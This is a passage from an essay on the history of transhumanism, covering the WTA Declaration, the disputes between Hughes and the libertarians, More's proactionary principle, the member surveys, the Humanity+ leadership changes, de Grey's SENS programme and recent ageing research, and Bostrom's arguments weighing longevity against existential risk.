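| Party politics | Favour a decentralised order over democracy | Clause 7: transhumanism supports no party, politician or platform |

Hughes thought the fifth clause set the WTA apart from the extropians, who in his view usually dismissed talk of catastrophe. This is a little unfair to More, who had asked for caution, but the Declaration went further than he did by naming extinction as a possible result.

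He also read the sixth clause as support for democratic control of technology. The clause does not mention democracy, and an extropian could have argued that private courts carry out responsible decisions. The FAQ that came with the Declaration is clearer. It suggests that new technologies will reach the poor as they get cheaper, but acknowledges that the rich might buy intelligence, earn more and pull further ahead. It argues that a society that finds this unacceptable should redistribute wealth, perhaps by paying for genetic enhancements through social security. It also recommends stable democracies and a stronger international rule of law to help humans and posthumans live together.

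Hughes called the seventh clause utilitarian, and it clearly shows Pearce's influence. But someone can want all sentient beings to do well without believing we should maximise total happiness, so a defender of individual rights could sign it too. The promise of party neutrality allowed socialists and libertarians to join the same association. It also left open the question on which they disagreed most, who should regulate enhancement and pay for it.

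### Deciding who did not belong

A dispute over a neo-Nazi website put limits on this tolerance. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a site in the Transhuman webring, a group of websites that linked to one another, was full of white nationalist essays and quotations from Hitler. The site's founder, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, also promoted "Prometheism", which aimed to create a superior species through breeding and genetic engineering and approved of state coercion to do so.

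Members of the webring argued about whether a neo-Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether the site should stay. Some said racism and totalitarianism contradicted the movement's humanist roots, and others worried about bad publicity. Defenders of free speech wanted to let every self-described transhumanist speak. The webring's owner refused to expel the site and closed the ring instead. Its members then split between a new ring that banned racist sites and another, run by Eugenicus, for opponents of "political correctness".

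The webring did not belong to the WTA, but in February 2002 the association adopted two statements. In one, it declared all doctrines of racial or ethnic supremacy incompatible with transhumanism and organisations advocating them unwelcome as affiliates. In the other, it named Eugenicus and his group as unacceptable, along with UFO cults and the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity.

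Eugenicus was a transhumanist in the minimal sense that he wanted to use technology to exceed human limits. Hughes conceded that transhumanism's core ideas could be combined with any secular ideology. The WTA could exclude racists only because it had commitments beyond those ideas, above all to the well-being of all sentient beings. Libertarians who opposed all redistribution could still belong.

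### Hughes's case in *Citizen Cyborg*

Hughes became the WTA's secretary and did much of the work of making it a functioning organisation. In January 2002 he announced a board that included Bostrom, Pearce and Yudkowsky, partly because people kept confusing his opinions with the association's (Hughes 2002, *WTA Officers and Membership*). Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) argues for democratic transhumanism, which goes well beyond the neutral Declaration.

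Hughes wanted public agencies to test enhancements as they test medicines, governments to fund research on them, and public health systems to pay for them. He thought adults should decide for themselves whether to use a safe enhancement, and that agencies should not reject one for being unnatural or unpopular.

He based rights on being an intelligent person, human or not, so a self-aware machine or a posthuman would have the same claim to citizenship as a human adult. Children and great apes would have a right to life but need guardians, while simpler animals would have protection from cruelty. An embryo or a brain-dead body would not be a person.

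Hughes also had a practical argument aimed at libertarians, who wanted the same technologies. He argued that an unregulated market would provoke the bans they feared most. Suppose a company sells an untested gene treatment that makes children much better at school and costs $200,000. Some of the children fall ill, and the others take many of the best university places. Most voters cannot afford the treatment and are frightened of it, so they elect politicians who promise to ban it. If a public agency had tested the treatment and every family could have it free, most voters would have had a reason to defend it.

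There is some evidence that accidents can cause a backlash. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene-therapy trials, and the death set the whole field back by years. But the FDA had already been regulating the trial, so regulation does not reliably prevent a backlash.

### Libertarian replies

Libertarians answered that regulators cause deaths by delaying good treatments. An official who approves a harmful drug may face an inquiry, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good drug came late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened drug law in 1962, though other researchers pointed out that the decline had started earlier. Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative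 that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around the world. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug.

Delay usually matters less for enhancement than for medicine. A cancer patient may die while waiting for a treatment, but a healthy student who waits three years for a better memory still has a normal memory in the meantime. The libertarian argument is much more persuasive for drugs that slow ageing, because people die while waiting for them.

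Libertarians also expected prices to fall without public funding. The history of HIV drugs gives some support to both sides. Treatment cost over $10,000 per patient a year in 2000, and in 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350. Competition cut the price, but many patients in Africa could not afford even $350 and got treatment only when governments and foreign donors paid.

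Their most serious objection was that democratic majorities can abuse their power. Ronald Bailey, who reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* for *Reason*, thought decisions about birth and death needed protection even from such majorities. American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and several European democracies had similar programmes. The US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927, so neither elections nor courts protected the victims.

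Hughes could reply that he wanted the state to pay for enhancement and never to impose it. That difference matters, but a government that pays also chooses what to pay for. If it funded embryo tests for deafness and gave deaf children little support, parents would feel pressure to use the tests even if no official forced them. Keeping the state out of health care, however, would not have stopped the sterilisations, which required only a legislature and willing doctors. A constitutional right to control one's own reproduction would address that danger more directly, and Hughes and Bailey could both support one.

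### Would enhancement destroy equality?

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama based equal rights on a shared human nature, which he called Factor X. He thought that if genetic engineering disturbed it, people who had engineered themselves into something better might claim greater rights. Making enhancement cheaper or free would not have satisfied him.

In a 2001 speech quoted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008), the American health lawyer George Annas predicted that unenhanced people would see posthumans as a threat and imprison or kill them, or that posthumans would enslave or slaughter everyone else. He called this "genetic genocide". With two colleagues, he proposed a treaty to make inheritable genetic changes to humans a crime against humanity.

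Transhumanists replied that equal rights have never required equal abilities. A Nobel laureate and a person with a severe learning disability have the same right to life, and clever people do not get extra votes. Fukuyama never says exactly what Factor X is, so it is hard to see why a better memory would remove it. Bostrom argued in 2005 that posthumans could have dignity too, and that recognising theirs need not diminish ours. Hughes's theory leads to a similar conclusion, because under it both humans and posthumans would be persons.

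These are good replies to the claim that enhancement would leave equal rights without a foundation, but they are weaker against Annas, who asks how people would behave. Powerful groups have often mistreated weaker ones regardless of the prevailing moral theory, and the gap between posthumans and humans could be much larger than any gap between people now. Hughes's levels of citizenship might even give posthumans an excuse. If children need guardians because they reason less well than adults, a posthuman could say the same about ordinary adults. Hughes has to insist that intelligence above the level of an ordinary adult brings no extra authority, and posthumans would have to agree.

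Annas's treaty is an odd response to one of his two scenarios, in which unenhanced people do the killing, because it would ban the potential victims. The treaty would also have to work in every country with a capable laboratory.

In the survey that Reynolds discusses, only 46% of WTA members believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society. He inferred that a majority foresaw serious conflict, but some of the other 54% may have been unsure.

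### The proactionary principle

In 2004 Max More proposed the proactionary principle, a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology, as an alternative to the precautionary principle. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists had agreed on a well-known version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Under this version, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

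More's 2005 version has ten clauses.

| Clause | Proactionary principle | Precautionary principle (Wingspread) |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who want a restriction must justify it | Those who want the new activity must justify it |
| Objectivity | Use explicit, scientific forecasts and guard against bias | Act before the science is complete |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every option, including doing nothing, and count lost benefits | Consider every option, including doing nothing |
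| Openness | Hear everyone whom the decision may affect | Much the same |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | No equivalent |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | A threat need not be proven to justify action |
| Symmetry | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard | Deals with the risks of human activities |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and no more than necessary | Sets no minimum probability |
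| Priorities | Put people before other species, health before the environment, and immediate, certain or irreversible harms before others | Protects health and the environment together |
| Renewal | Fix a time to reconsider the decision | No equivalent |

Suppose a drug lets healthy adults learn a language in two-thirds of the usual time. In two years of human trials, the worst side effect is headaches. But mice that take the drug lose their memory early in old age, and researchers would need 20 years to find out whether the same happens to people.

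Under the Wingspread version, the mice are evidence of a serious threat and the company must show that its drug is safe. It cannot do that for 20 years, so the drug stays off the market.

Under More's principle, whoever wants to ban the drug has to justify the ban. Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance that people react as the mice did, and that if they do, 5% of long-term users will get early dementia. Each long-term user's risk is then 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. A regulator would weigh this against 20 years of lost learning for everyone who wants the drug. It might well let adults buy it with a clear warning, require regular memory tests and reconsider after five years.

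If the trials had found liver failure in one user in 50, both principles would keep the drug off the market. The principles differ on serious harms that are possible but unproven. More asks for an objective forecast of such harms, but the evidence for one is missing, and the result in this example depends entirely on the experts' 2% estimate. The average also leaves out how widely the possible outcomes differ. If ten million people took the drug, it would probably cause no dementia, but there would be a 2% chance that it caused half a million cases.

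Milder versions of the precautionary principle leave less room for disagreement. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A regulator who applied this idea to drugs could also settle for warnings and memory tests.

More had moved somewhat towards Hughes. In 1991 he had wanted to abolish the FDA, whereas the proactionary principle assumes that there will sometimes be good reason to restrict a technology. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) includes the principle in its part on better decision-making, beside an essay by Hanson on using bets to forecast science. But they still disagreed about the burden of proof. Drug law requires a company to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and Hughes wanted to extend that system to enhancement.

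The principle is hard to apply to singularitarian worries. In 2005, a superintelligence that might kill everyone was a hypothetical and distant threat, so the triage clause would have given it lower priority than malaria. But More also gave priority to irreversible harms, which would favor ranking it higher because extinction is irreversible. The principle doesn't specify which consideration takes precedence.

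### What the surveys found

Surveys could show whether transhumanists in general agreed with More or with Hughes, but all of them relied on volunteers. Hughes reports that in the extropian list's poll of February and March 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Another 15% favoured alternative political systems, mostly with a minimal state. More than 80% were male and over half were under 30. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough or upheaval that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017.

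Libertarians were a minority in two surveys of the WTA's members. In January 2006 someone on the extropian list suggested that the association was socialist, and Hughes (2006) replied with the survey results in *Politics of the WTA*. Plain libertarians made up 11% of respondents in 2003 and 10% in 2005, while anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to replace the state entirely, fell from 4% to 2%. Hughes also counted "European liberals", at 6% and then 7%, as libertarians. Many European liberals accept a welfare state, so his grouping probably overstates the libertarian share.

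In three surveys up to 2007, Hughes counted twice as many left-wing members as conservatives and libertarians combined. In the last survey, 16% chose the label "technoprogressive", the newer name for democratic transhumanists. The polls covered different groups, so the results do not show that extropians changed their minds. Libertarians may just have stayed on the older list.

Hughes also had a critic on the left, Carrico, who doubted his picture of the movement. In Amor Mundi's *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), Carrico wondered whether this picture came from deception, self-deception or public relations, and mocked Hughes for invoking the Enlightenment philosophers Condorcet and Diderot in support of transhumanism. The surveys show that many members placed themselves on the left, although they cannot establish Hughes's motives.

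Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that more than 1,100 people answered the first two surveys. That is a large response for an association with about 3,000 members in 2005, and the split between American and other respondents roughly matched the membership. But members who cared most about the WTA were probably more likely to reply. Reynolds reports that 90% of respondents to the third survey were male, so the association's broader politics had not attracted many more women.

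The 2005 results show what members agreed on:

- 95% believed people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities and control their lives.
- 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent.
- 81% had an ethical code that included the well-being of all sentient beings.
- 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer.
- 78% would consider uploading if it were their only way to remain conscious.

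Greater intelligence was therefore somewhat more popular than very long life, even though opposition to death is often seen as what unites the movement.

Hughes proposed the ten statements with the most agreement as a test of whether someone is a transhumanist. Agreeing with five would count as a pass, and 96% of respondents passed. A high pass rate was almost inevitable because he had chosen the statements that these same people agreed with most. One statement supported abortion rights and two rejected divine guidance, so many secular liberals with no interest in becoming posthuman might do fairly well. Finding out whether the test works would require comparing these results with those of outsiders.

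About a quarter of respondents were religious or spiritual. One religious group, the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011), had 120 members at the end of 2010. On cultural issues, 51% were progressive and 7% conservative, but on economics, 35% were conservative and 21% progressive. On Hughes's map, many of them were therefore closer to the extropians than to him.

*Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) describes a later online poll of 49 questions that drew 818 replies in nine days. Anyone could answer it, so it is weaker evidence about the movement than the member surveys.

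### Humanity+ and the 2009 election

Hughes, the WTA's executive director since 2004, resigned in November 2006, mainly to spend more time on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he had founded with Bostrom. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), Giulio Prisco, the association's vice-chair, replaced him.

The WTA then renamed itself Humanity+. Hughes later dated the change to 2009, but the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008) already uses the new name. In *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009), the Canadian futurist George Dvorsky cited the group's new magazine and a recent conference in California as signs of its wider reach.

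In 2012 Hughes wrote that libertarians and singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board and push out the left. He said their allies included Patri Friedman, a promoter of self-governing settlements at sea and a grandson of the free-market economist Milton Friedman. Hughes added that money from the investor Peter Thiel then helped these groups dominate the movement.

The results only partly fit this story. Members voted from 12 to 15 January, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists eight winners. They included Friedman and Sonia Arrison, a policy analyst who favoured free markets, but also Dvorsky, Mike Treder, Mike LaTorra and Goertzel, who all had ties to Hughes's institute. Hughes stayed on the board, and in August he sent out a press release, which Clement forwarded with his congratulations in *Alex Lightman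 Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (2009).

The larger departure came a year later, in January 2010, when the IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" and that Goertzel would chair the board. The IEET did not mention a takeover, although organisations often keep quiet about such things. One reader called the departure a "divorce" and hoped that Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism". Another thanked Hughes for putting up with "rightists" for years. There was clearly some hostility, but the dates suggest a gradual separation more than a takeover in one election.

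The nearest thing to an account from the other side is *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), which a longevity advocate posted on Fight Aging! on the first day of voting. He liked the new name but thought the organisation had become too cautious and too interested in policy and government. He preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly". The post shows why some people wanted a change, but not that anyone organised a campaign.

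Apart from their left-right differences, transhumanists also disagreed about how visionary they should sound. Around the same time, the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that met in virtual worlds, published a manifesto. The philosopher Russell Blackford interpreted it as a response to the debate about the association's branding and mission.

Left-wing members may have had less influence over the vote than the surveys suggest. Basic WTA membership was free, but only members who paid dues could vote or stand for election. Voting members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association could also vote. Nobody has published a breakdown of who voted for whom, so it is possible that libertarians organised better, that left-wing members did not vote, or that members chose familiar names without thinking much about economics.

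The new board's next step also fits poorly with Hughes's account. In March 2009 the board adopted a revised Declaration that called for heavy funding to reduce existential risks and preserve life and health, and for policymakers to show solidarity with people around the world. Work on the revision had begun before the election, but a board under firm libertarian control would probably have changed that language.

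Hughes's pairing of singularitarians with libertarians is doubtful too. In a later survey by his own institute, 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* suggests that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to revolutionaries.

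## 2003 to 2010: how much priority to give the defeat of ageing

Transhumanists wanted much longer lives, but few had a plan beyond general medical progress and cryonics for those who died too soon. Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself the biology of ageing, offered a specific one. In *Time to talk SENS*, de Grey, Ames and colleagues (2002) surveyed the damage that builds up in ageing bodies and claimed that existing or foreseeable biotechnology could reverse every major kind. SENS stands for "Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence". Senescence is negligible when the risk of dying no longer rises measurably with age, although people would still die in accidents.

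### Repairing seven kinds of damage

In de Grey's account of ageing, metabolism, the chemistry that keeps us alive, constantly damages the body. The body repairs most of the damage, but a little remains, builds up over decades and eventually causes disease. Geriatric medicine treats the diseases, an approach de Grey considered hopeless while the damage kept growing. Many gerontologists hoped to slow the damage by adjusting metabolism, for instance with drugs that imitate the effects of a very low-calorie diet. Such diets lengthen the lives of mice and rats by up to half, but de Grey expected them to do little for humans. He argued that animals evolved this response to survive famines, and famines last no longer for a long-lived species than for a short-lived one.

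De Grey proposed to leave metabolism alone and periodically remove the damage, as the owner of a vintage car replaces rusty parts. Healthy 20-year-olds have very little of this damage, so people can evidently live without it, and doctors could remove it without knowing exactly how it causes disease. The 2002 paper had nine categories of damage, which de Grey later merged into seven (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025, *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*). His essay for BBVA OpenMind, *Background*, lists a repair for each.

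| Damage | Example of the harm | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cells | Parkinson's disease, muscle wasting | Add stem cells |
| Unwanted cells that refuse to die | Spent immune cells accumulate | Kill them with targeted drugs or viruses |
| Changes to the DNA in the cell nucleus | Cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours keep growing |
| Waste inside cells | Clogged arteries, some forms of blindness | Supply enzymes that can digest it |
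| Waste between cells | Plaques in Alzheimer's disease | Vaccinate, so that immune cells clear it |
| Chemical links that stiffen tissue | Rigid arteries, high blood pressure | Break the links with drugs or enzymes |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Many degenerative diseases | Put working copies of 13 genes in the nucleus |

The cancer proposal is the most drastic. Deleting those genes throughout the body would stop tumours before they became dangerous, but the skin, gut and blood would eventually lose the ability to renew themselves, so patients would need fresh stem cells about once a decade for the rest of their lives.

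De Grey thought his list of categories of ageing damage was complete because nobody had discovered a new category since 1982. But the categories are broad, so a newly discovered type of damage could fit into one of them even if the repair he proposed for that category would not fix it.

### Longevity escape velocity

The first repairs would only have to keep people alive until better ones arrived. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which therapies add more than a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year.

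De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, worked out roughly how fast medicine would have to improve. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, the two effects would cancel out. A woman of 60 with a 1% chance of dying in the coming year would still have about a 1% chance at 61.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Her risk at 60 | At 75 | At 90 |
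|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

If the risk of death at each age fell by 10% a year, a woman would be slightly less likely to die at 90 than she was at 60. De Grey concluded that if this pace continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

Death rates in rich countries have typically fallen by 1 or 2% a year. A fall of 10% a year would halve them about every six and a half years. De Grey thought this was possible because a first round of therapies that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give people another 20 years to wait for the second round, and 20 years is a long time in science. Like Yudkowsky's calculation about computers, his argument depends on later steps being not much harder than earlier ones. They might well be harder, since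 the first therapies would presumably remove the easiest damage, and nobody knows what goes wrong in a body at 150.

De Grey also forecast that, with about $100 million a year, researchers would probably need only ten years to treble the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life. He expected therapies for humans to take at least 25 years and perhaps 100. The ten years passed without any such mice, but he never had anything like that much money. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González observe that SENS often attributes weak evidence to a lack of funding rather than a fault in the theory. That explanation may be correct, but it means a missed deadline can hardly ever count against the plan.

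### The critics and the $20,000 challenge

In November 2005, 28 researchers, including some of the best-known in the field, such as Leonard Guarente, Tom Kirkwood and Linda Partridge, attacked de Grey's plan in *EMBO Reports*. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), they objected that none of his therapies had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism, let alone a human. They considered each proposal very optimistic and rejected the idea that the whole package would make old people young within our lifetimes.

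De Grey replied in the same issue with "Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology". The reply has some force, because an expert on ageing is not necessarily an expert on gene therapy or stem cells. He could also say that repairing one kind of damage will not lengthen life much if the other six still kill. But that makes the plan hard to test, because the decisive experiment cannot be done until all seven repairs exist.

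Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, had trouble finding a gerontologist who would criticise SENS in detail. In July 2005 he offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". The magazine promised half the money and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation the other half, according to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. Five teams entered and three met the terms. The five judges included Craig Venter, a pioneer of human genome sequencing, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer.

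In July 2006 the judges decided nobody had won. Myhrvold placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". Venter thought the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues, had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's supporters had not made a compelling case for it. Pontin gave Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 anyway, and the foundation refused to pay its share.

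Both sides were dissatisfied. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that none of the judges had relevant expertise and that they had ignored evidence that de Grey misrepresented research. De Grey, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, thought the verdict was stronger because the judges accepted SENS as a topic for debate despite doubting it. But Pontin had set challengers a nearly impossible task. Estep himself conceded that an untested plan is extremely difficult to prove wrong, so the fact that SENS survived the challenge is very little evidence that it would work.

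One of Estep's objections, about epigenetic changes, has become more important since. The chemical marks that control which genes are active in our cells gradually change as we age. De Grey thought these changes, like mutations in the nucleus, mattered only when they caused cancer. Estep cited studies of mice and human twins in which the marks changed with age, and argued that de Grey had no grounds for calling his list complete.

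### Ageing research in 2025 and 2026

The best-funded approach to rejuvenation now targets those marks. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Partial reprogramming uses some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope of making a cell younger without changing its type, such as nerve or skin. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that Altos Labs, one of several companies in the field, started in 2022 with $3 billion. De Grey had asked for $100 million a year.

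In April 2026 a doctor in California gave a man with advanced glaucoma the first human dose of ER-100, a reprogramming therapy. Life Biosciences, the company behind it, presented results from three patients in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three had early signs of better vision. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！* (2026, in Chinese) adds that all three received the lowest dose and that the results are from day 56. The patients were due to take an antibiotic for 56 days to keep the added genes switched on, so nobody knows yet whether the improvement lasts once the genes are off.

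If larger trials confirm the benefit, Estep's doubts about de Grey's list will look better founded. But restoring a damaged optic nerve would be weak evidence that the same marks drive ageing in the rest of the body.

Researchers also need a way to measure success without waiting decades for people to die. Ageing clocks estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the blood or other tissue. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a drug for a lung disease in which six protein-based clocks gave younger readings. The drug may have slowed ageing or just made sick patients healthier.

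Animal results have improved too. In 2025 a group led by Partridge, one of the 28 critics, extended the median lifespan of mice by roughly 30% by combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib. However, the drugs slow ageing rather than repair it, and the mice started taking them when young. In *Inflated expectations* (2024), Gems, Okholm and Lemoine doubt that human ageing is as easy to change as that of short-lived animals. No treatment has yet been shown to extend the maximum human lifespan, and longevity escape velocity remains a hypothesis.

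### The dragon and the empty galaxies

Whether to make ageing a priority also depends on ethics, and Bostrom made two arguments about it that seem to point in opposite directions.

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2005) describes a planet whose people must feed a dragon thousands of their elders every evening and have adapted to doing so. The king builds railways to deliver the victims, and his adviser on morality explains that human life is nobler because the dragon ends it. When scientists say they could build a missile to kill the dragon, the king is busy fighting tigers and rattlesnakes. He finally agrees after a small boy says he wants his grandmother back. The missile works, and the king asks why they started so late.

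The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom took most of the adviser's speech from contemporary writers such as Kass. He estimated that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or 37 million a year. He argued that if ageing is as bad as the dragon, searching for a cure is an "urgent, screaming moral imperative".

The story is less reckless than this slogan. A week before the planned launch, the scientists say they are ready. Launching then would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years, so the king sends them back to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean 146 million deaths, so his caution is justified if another week of checks lowers the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point.

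In the fable, a failed missile only causes delay, but Bostrom had already considered failures that would end everything. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) began with what humanity might lose by settling space slowly. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion lives. Simulated people would need far less room, and on his estimates of computing power, the loss would then be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

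Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. If a settled supercluster would support the same number of happy people for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, which is as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just one in 100 million.

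The answer is very different on what Bostrom called a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the living, not because it prevents trillions of others from being born. Suppose a cure for ageing would give each of the six billion people alive in 2003 the same very long life. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would mean losing 60 million of those lives on average, and a year's delay would mean losing 37 million, the number of people who die of ageing each year. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to about 20 months.

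The two arguments make different moral assumptions about whether we have reason to bring about happy lives that would otherwise never exist. Someone who gives those lives full weight should accept almost any delay for the sake of safety. On the person-affecting view, which gives them no weight, the danger of extinction has to be balanced against the certainty that people are dying of old age. Bostrom did not choose between these views in 2003, but he saw that the person-affecting view favours faster progress, and he returned to the calculation in 2026.

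The enormous figure also depends on how long humanity would last. If humanity survived its present dangers but died out after 10,000 years anyway, raising its chance of surviving them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 100 years.

The two arguments conflict only when the quickest way to cure ageing is also dangerous. Research on arthritic joints or clogged arteries is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so a person could accept both arguments and fund it immediately. Superintelligence does create a conflict, because it might cure ageing but might also kill everyone.

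### How the currents ranked the problem

Extropians thought people had a right to fight their own ageing, with cryonics as a fallback. De Grey's plan needed more money than individuals could spend on themselves, but his foundation raised it in a way extropians could approve of. It collected private donations and offered a prize, worth $3.5 million by 2006, to scientists who slowed or reversed ageing. A prize pays for results, so no official has to decide in advance which method is best.

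Democratic transhumanists found an argument for public funding in the work of mainstream gerontologists. In 2006 Jay Olshansky, Daniel Perry, Richard Miller and Robert Butler called for a "longevity dividend", the health and wealth that a society would gain if its people aged more slowly. All but Perry had signed the attack on de Grey. The four wanted the United States to spend $3 billion a year on delaying ageing by about seven years. The risk of dying doubles roughly every seven years of adult life, so the delay would roughly halve the risk at any given age. Hughes's institute took up the cause.

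The health gains are much easier to predict than the savings. If people stayed well for seven more years and then had the same final illnesses, hospitals would face similar costs later. Governments would save money only if people also worked longer or had shorter final illnesses.

Singularitarians wanted to make AI safe first, because they expected a friendly superintelligence to solve ageing along with most other problems. If direct research would produce a cure in 2060 and a friendly superintelligence would produce one in 2045, the research would save nobody by itself. But if the superintelligence arrived in 2080, or if governments banned it, stopping the research would have meant 20 or more extra years of deaths from ageing. Since nobody could predict these dates with any confidence, it made sense to keep some people working on ageing as insurance.

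Pearce's premises give longer life a lower priority because they put reducing suffering first. He has no reason to defend ageing, which causes pain, frailty and grief, and he expects people to overcome it. But he would also want to change the brain's capacity for misery, because on his premises another 200 years are no benefit to a person who is miserable for most of them.

### Boredom and meaning

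Critics outside the movement doubted that very long lives would be worth having. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for 300 years thanks to an elixir. Everything now bores her, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams thought this boredom would eventually happen to anybody whose character stayed the same, because they would sooner or later have had every experience that could matter to someone like them. He added that people whose characters kept changing would have no clear reason to care about the very different people they would become.

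The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered in 1994 that people can enjoy many pleasures repeatedly, including good meals, music, sex and friendship. Character also changes gradually in ordinary life. A woman of 70 may have little in common with the girl she was at ten, yet few people would call that a reason for the girl to die young. Williams's argument is strongest against a life that can never end. It gives little reason to refuse another 50 healthy years, and de Grey's plan would not prevent anyone from stopping treatment.

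Kass argued that we take life seriously because we know our time is limited. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900 without making people obviously less serious, but this is weak evidence against his view, because much of the rise came from fewer children dying. A better reply is that defeating ageing would not remove death or deadlines. A person of 300 could still die in a car crash, and parents would still have only a few years with a small child.

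The American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel raised a different objection in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped to die at 75 because after that age people's abilities deteriorate and they become a burden. In response, *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) cites research on the biology of ageing, such as the discovery that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Emanuel's objection would not apply to therapies that kept people vigorous, but it remains a good reason to oppose treatments that only prolong frailty, which Bostrom also opposed.

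### Population, access and power

Overpopulation depends on births as well as deaths. If a million people never died and had one child per couple, they would have half a million children, a quarter of a million grandchildren, and so on, and the total would never reach two million. With two children per couple, every generation would add another million. In 2010 Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova calculated that if people in Sweden stopped ageing at 60, the population would grow by only 22% in a century, from 9.1 to 11 million. Swedish women have few children, so the growth would be much faster in a country with large families.

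De Grey expected overpopulation to take many decades to develop, and Bostrom suggested that people might have fewer children and have them later. More opposed any rule that made people choose between longevity treatment and a child. His position would be hard to maintain if people did not limit births voluntarily, because someone's freedom would then have to be restricted.

De Grey worried more about access. He warned that there might be violence on a huge scale if only the rich could get rejuvenation therapies, as was then the case with AIDS drugs. He proposed paying for universal treatment with the money that societies now spend on pensions, which would be unnecessary because nobody would be too frail to work. But governments would have to pay for the treatments years before they collected the savings, and voters who had looked forward to retirement might not see its abolition as a benefit.

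Unequal access is also a doubtful reason to ban a therapy, because a ban would leave the poor no healthier and would prevent the competition that might make the therapy cheap. Unequal access is a much better reason to fund the therapy publicly, as Hughes proposed.

Death also removes people from power. Political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. This suggests that waiting for a tyrant to die is a poor way to end tyranny, though it sometimes works, as in Spain, which became a democracy soon after Franco's death in 1975.

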